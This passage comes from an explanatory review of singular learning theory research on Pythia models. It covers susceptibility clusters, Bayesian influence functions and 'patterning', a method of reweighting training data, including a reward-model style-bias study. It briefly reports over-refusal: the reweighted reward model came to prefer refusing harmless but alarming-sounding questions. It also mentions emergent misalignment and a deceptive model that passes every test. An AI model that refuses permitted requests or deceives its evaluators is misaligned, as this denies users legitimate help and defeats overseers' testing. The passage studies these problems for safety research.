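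UMAP can distort distances and density, so the shape of the serpent is weak evidence by itself, and the team relied on large features that they could check in the original 16 dimensions. The overall layout was similar in all four copies of the model, but these had the same architecture and data, so the similarity doesn't show whether a larger model would have a similar layout.

### Five hundred clusters

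In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and replaced the visual inspection with an algorithm. They measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 kinds of text, and connected each token to its nearest neighbours. The algorithm searched for groups with low conductance, meaning that few of a group's connections lead outside it. After each attempt, it set aside the tokens it had found and started again elsewhere.

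This produced 510 clusters, many of which depend on how a token is used. An asterisk for multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and the bracket in f(x) is in a different cluster from the bracket in a multiple-choice option like (a). A cluster can also contain different tokens, such as the letters h, u, y, o and w used as variables after a multiplication sign. Other clusters correspond to successive parts of an HTML tag.

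Gordon and colleagues have a theory of why such clusters form. They break the statistics of the text into modes, which are patterns that explain why certain tokens follow certain contexts. After a full stop, for example, one mode might distinguish contexts that lead to a new sentence from contexts that lead to a new line. A token's susceptibility is the sum, over all modes, of how strongly the token fits the mode multiplied by how strongly the model responds to that mode. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities, but so should tokens that differ only in ways the model doesn't respond to. Calculating the modes would require the true probability of every continuation, which nobody knows, so any match between a cluster and a mode remains a hypothesis.

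The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The labels warrant some caution, because people and language models can both find a theme in almost any list. The team also examined 30 random clusters more closely and judged that in most of them, over 90% of the examples fitted a single theme. But some themes are easy to find. Seven of the twelve groups highlighted on the team's map contain just one token in varying contexts.

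The team also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which depends less on judgement. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to break a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The team used features from Pythia-70M, because none were available for the smaller model, and found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters, so the two methods clearly overlap. The unmatched clusters are harder to interpret, since a token can have several autoencoder features but belongs to at most one cluster.

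They also tested the clusters in Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The tokens in each cluster stayed closer together than random groups did, so the clusters are not a peculiarity of one small model. But a cluster of commas in email addresses might stay together in almost any competent model, which would reveal more about the text than about the network. When the team ran the clustering from scratch on larger models, it found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models should respond to more patterns, so the drop suggests that the method loses detail as models grow. The team's possible explanations include responses to many patterns blurring together and poorer sampling.

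### The influence of single training examples

The same covariance can estimate how one training example affects a model's predictions. The classical tool for this is the influence function, which estimates how the trained parameters would move if an example counted slightly more. For the loss on a test example j, the influence of training example i is

−∇ℓⱼᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of the training loss's second derivatives. In a singular model some directions have no curvature, so H has no inverse, much as zero has no reciprocal. The matrix is also far too large to compute for a modern network. Practical methods add a small constant to the curvature and approximate the rest. A leading one, EK-FAC, does this with smaller matrices for each layer.

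*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids inverting the Hessian by using −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ), the negative covariance between the losses on two examples over samples from the local posterior. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together as the parameters vary, giving more weight to one example should lower the loss on the other. This is the susceptibility formula with a prediction's loss in place of a head's loss. In regular models, the leading term of this Bayesian influence function is the classical influence function. Hoogland conceived and led the project, and Murfet gave feedback but is not an author.

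The team tested accuracy by retraining an image classifier on many random subsets of its data and checking how well each method had predicted the resulting losses. The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with small datasets and slightly worse with large ones. It took around five times as long on this network, which has about 2 million parameters. On Pythia-14M it was less accurate than EK-FAC, which the team attributes to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

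Its speed advantage appears in larger models, because it has no matrices to fit beforehand. For the largest Pythia models in the comparison, it was about a hundred times faster with 400 training sequences and 18 test prompts. It also measures the influence between every pair of tokens in one run. In Pythia-2.8B, "She" was strongly linked to the French "elle", and "3" to "three". But retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so nobody checked the method's accuracy on them.

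### Dependence on the sampler

All these measurements have the same sampling problems as the LLC. The inverse temperature β and the penalty strength γ are part of the definition of the local posterior, so changing them changes the quantity being measured. Kreer and colleagues found that their image results were stable over a wide range of settings, but they have no rigorous way to choose the settings, especially for language models.

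*Structural Inference* and the embryology study both used plain SGLD, with only 100 draws per chain for the token-level values. Plain SGLD was the less reliable sampler in Hitchcock and Hoogland's later test on a language model. Four separately trained models agree on the induction result, so random error is unlikely to explain it, but a consistent bias could affect all four. Gordon and colleagues used the preconditioned version, but their largest models are around the size of the Pythia model in which Ji and colleagues found that standard settings moved the samples much too far.

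A more direct test is to predict how a change in the training data will affect a model and then retrain the model to check, as patterning requires.

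## From reading a model to reshaping its training data

The later MATS listing proposed three safety projects that need predictions of this kind: removing knowledge from a trained model (unlearning), finding data that brings out harmful outputs (elicitation), and predicting emergent misalignment. MATS gave Bayesian influence functions as an example of a method for unlearning, presumably because they could identify the training examples behind the unwanted knowledge.

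In emergent misalignment, training on insecure code makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, and the mentors wanted to predict how much harmful code this takes. One possible explanation in SLT's terms is that "write insecure code" and "be harmful in general" both fit the new data, and the posterior gives more weight to general harmfulness if it is simpler. But a susceptibility measured on harmless data is only a slope at the starting point, so it might not predict a sudden change as harmful code is added.

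Murfet and colleagues have published two papers in which they retrain models on altered data. Both are about patterning, a general method for choosing training data that gives a model a specified property. Neither tests any of these projects, and it is unclear whether the stream or Timaeus has published results on them elsewhere. Work on elicitation was at least in progress in 2025. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Embryology of AI*, Hoogland said that Timaeus was developing applications for it, and Murfet thought the work on training data might help the UK AI Security Institute with its own elicitation research.

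### How patterning works

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe the method as the reverse of interpretability. An interpretability researcher starts from a trained model and asks what structure the data produced. Patterning starts from the structure and works back to the data:

1. Choose some measurable quantities, such as the losses on two tests.
2. Estimate how the posterior average of each quantity responds to extra weight on each training example. These susceptibilities form a matrix χ, with a row for each quantity and a column for each example.
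3. Set a target dμ, which lists how much each average should change.
4. Apply the pseudo-inverse of χ to the target. This gives the smallest change in the examples' weights that should produce it.
5. Retrain the model with the new weights.
6. Check whether it changed as intended.

Suppose there are three training examples, and the target is to raise the loss on test A by 1 and lower the loss on test B by 1. Each unit of extra weight on example 1 lowers A by 1 and raises B by 1. Example 2 only raises A, and example 3 only lowers B, again by 1. Dropping example 1 would meet the target, and so would doubling the weight of the other two. The pseudo-inverse gives the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which takes 2/3 from the weight of example 1 and adds 1/3 to each of the others. In symbols, the new weights are

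ρ = 1 + α χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹ dμ

where α sets the strength of the change.

### Two experiments on small models

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the two-layer language model from the earlier studies. They targeted the model's second principal component because it separates this circuit from the other heads. Under the formula, this meant changing the weight of tokens that score strongly on the component, mostly tokens that continue a repeated sequence. They multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting.

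At 0, almost no induction heads formed. At 2 and 4 they formed earlier than usual, and the models at 4 often had three, while the unmodified models had one or two. This agrees with the prediction, but it isn't very surprising. A simple rule for spotting repeated sequences picks out much the same tokens, and nobody would expect a model to learn to continue repetitions if they don't count toward its loss. Measuring the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

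The other experiment is more interesting because the right data is much less obvious. Small transformers learn to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data leaves out strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets of each kind. Researchers can tell which rule it learned by testing it on the missing strings, where a nesting model scores near 1 and a counting model scores near 0.

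Wang and Murfet wanted to influence this choice using only strings on which both rules agree. When two solutions are equally accurate, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC, so they looked for strings that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's. To find them, they compared susceptibilities in models that had learned each rule. The strings that most raised the LLC of nesting were typically valid strings with two extra closing brackets added at the end. Those chosen to raise the LLC of counting had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They generated thousands more strings of each type, replaced part of the training data with them, and trained 100 models on each version of the data.

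| Training data | Average score on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

All 100 models in the "almost nested" group learned to count. The "almost equal" strings had a weaker effect, and it did not arise as expected. They were supposed to raise the LLC of counting, but the LLC fell for both solutions, more so for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. The intervention still moved the models in the intended direction, which is more encouraging for the method than for the theory behind it.

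### A reward model with a taste for long answers

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a model with 9 billion parameters, about 3,000 times as many as the small language model. All three list Resolution as their affiliation.

They worked on a reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train a chatbot to produce high-scoring ones. It learns from pairs of responses in which the better one is labeled. In public datasets, the longer response is labeled better 56% to 63% of the time, and reward models exaggerate this imbalance into a strong preference for length. The RM-Bench benchmark measures this preference with right and wrong responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The right response has the more elaborate style on the easy split, the wrong response does on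 the hard split, and the styles match on the normal split.

The team trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs and found that it got only 42.4% right on the hard split, which is worse than guessing. They measured how each pair affected the loss on the three splits. They aimed to raise the loss on the easy split and lower it on the other two, mainly the hard one. About 5% of the pairs' new weights were negative, and the team swapped the labels on those pairs. They then retrained the model and averaged the results over five random seeds.

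| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-quantity target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-quantity target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the three-quantity target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard split and fell by 14.0 on the easy one, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 1.4 points. Debiasing should cause some loss on the easy split, because the model had been getting some of those answers right by relying on style. Accuracy on the normal split, where style can't help, fell by 1.5 points. The model relied less on style, but it became no better at judging content. Most of the gain on the hard split came from chat prompts, where accuracy rose by 36.0 points, compared with 0.3 on code.

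A simple length penalty didn't reproduce the result. When the team reweighted the pairs by length alone, at a comparable strength, accuracy reached 72.0% on the hard split but fell to 46.3% on the easy split, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. They didn't tune this version, so a gentler penalty might do better.

#### The safety regression

The three-quantity target also made some results worse. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to answer and the wrong one is to refuse. On the easy version of these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

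The team suspected that patterning had penalised long answers even where the alternative was a short refusal. They found 2,112 such training pairs, with an average weight of 0.27, against 0.97 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter of these weights were negative, which swapped the labels and trained the model to prefer the refusal. When the team set all 2,112 weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on the hard split remained. This is good evidence that researchers can trace a fault to particular data and fix it, although the team had to guess what to look for.

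They also tried a finer target, with separate losses for each split in five categories of prompt. This reduced the drop on alarming-sounding questions to 1.7 points and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points, but the gain on the hard split was smaller, at 10.2 points, and the drop on RewardBench 2 tripled to 4.3 points. The team sees the finer target as a subtler intervention, but the fifteen targets may simply fit RM-Bench more closely while worsening performance on everything else.

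#### Scoring on the benchmark that set the target

These explanations are hard to tell apart because RM-Bench's losses determine the training weights and its accuracies then measure success. An improvement could come from a real reduction in style bias or from adapting to this benchmark's particular prompts and rewritten responses. Three numbers are too few for the model to memorise individual answers, so the main result is probably not just an artefact, but its size on fresh examples is unknown. RewardBench 2 doesn't settle this, since the team consulted it when choosing the target and strength. A useful start would be to compute the weights from half of RM-Bench's prompts and score on the other half.

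The changes were also well outside the range where the linear theory applies. The formula required shifts about as large as the losses themselves, so the team used the theory to choose the direction of the changes and found their size by trial and error.

#### Other models and a cheaper rival

The weights from Gemma 2 9B also worked for other sizes of Gemma 2 without any new measurements. Accuracy on the hard split rose by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 for the 27-billion. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family, it rose by only 2.8 points. The weights must therefore capture something about the data, but they also depend partly on the model.

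In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduce formatting bias without retraining. They had a language model write 500 responses with and without Markdown, and looked for the sparse-autoencoder features that respond most reliably to the difference. They then set ten of these features to zero whenever the reward model scores a response. Accuracy on the hard split rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. The largest gain was 10.3 points, or 13.2 when they used RM-Bench's own responses to choose the features. The 13.2-point gain is the fairer comparison with patterning.

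The best figures for the two methods are therefore similar, though they come from different models. On Llama, SteerRM did much better than the borrowed patterning weights, with a gain of 9.2. SteerRM also needs far less compute, since patterning required about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs to measure the susceptibilities for Gemma 2 9B, before any retraining. Better data can raise scores more than either method. Wang and colleagues cite an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores 93.5% on the hard split after training on a new collection of tens of millions of preference pairs.

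### From style to values

The larger motive for this work is AI safety. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Murfet co-wrote, argues that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute the answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations. If so, tests alone can't establish that a model is safe. In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland said that current alignment methods are all ordinary training methods with different data, so alignment comes down to choosing the right data.

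Wang and Murfet give the example of an AI agent that should fetch cheese. If the cheese is usually in the corner, the agent may learn to go to the corner instead, because that is simpler. Patterning might make the corner solution more complex, so that the agent learns to fetch the cheese. They suggest that similar methods could one day limit power-seeking or deception, but describe these applications as "prospective".

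The reward-model paper presents style bias as a litmus test, since researchers who can't control it have little reason to expect to control anything more important. That seems right, but passing the test shows much less than failing it would. Style is easy to specify because one can change a response's length and keep its content. Honesty has no obvious equivalent, and the team expects traits like sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to be harder to separate from real quality. The team also did not train a chatbot with the reward model.

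A harder problem is that patterning needs some quantity that differs between the wanted and unwanted solutions. In the reward-model study this was the loss on a benchmark, so the method began with a fault that ordinary testing had already found. A deceptive model that behaves well in every test could have the same benchmark losses as an honest one. SLT suggests that the two models' losses might still differ when averaged over nearby parameters, but neither paper tests this on deception. The bracket experiment targeted internal complexity, but Wang and Murfet already had models that followed each rule and a test that distinguished them, and a developer worried about deception may have neither.

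### The capabilities objection

If researchers learn to build chosen structures into a model through its data, developers could use the same knowledge to make AI more capable. Hoogland says in the talk that "alignment techniques are capability techniques". In one of their first uses of patterning, Wang and Murfet made a useful ability develop sooner, although the reweighted models ended up worse at predicting ordinary text.

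Timaeus acknowledged the risk at its launch in 2023. It was seeking advice from other alignment researchers and promised to have arrangements for handling it by the end of its first research sprint, but did not say what they would be.

Murfet gave a fuller reply in May 2024, in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Murfet said the risk of developing more theory depended on what limits AI progress. If developers can reach dangerous capabilities without deeper theory, more theory adds little risk. If they get stuck, SLT might help them progress again, and Murfet said the trade-off would then need another look. Murfet believed that capabilities had needed essentially no theory so far, while alignment might well need it. Murfet said it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face catastrophe and then learn that a fairly small number of people could have prevented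 it by thinking hard for a few years. The group favoured research directions that seemed to help alignment more than capabilities, but Murfet admitted to having no systematic way of judging this.

That reply came well before patterning, and it mostly defends theoretical research. A practical method for shaping models through their data would be useful to developers whether or not they were stuck. At present they have little reason to adopt patterning, because it takes a lot of compute and other methods do as well or better. But Wang and Murfet expect the compute it needs to fall relative to that of training as models grow, and a version efficient enough for safety work could also be used for capabilities work.
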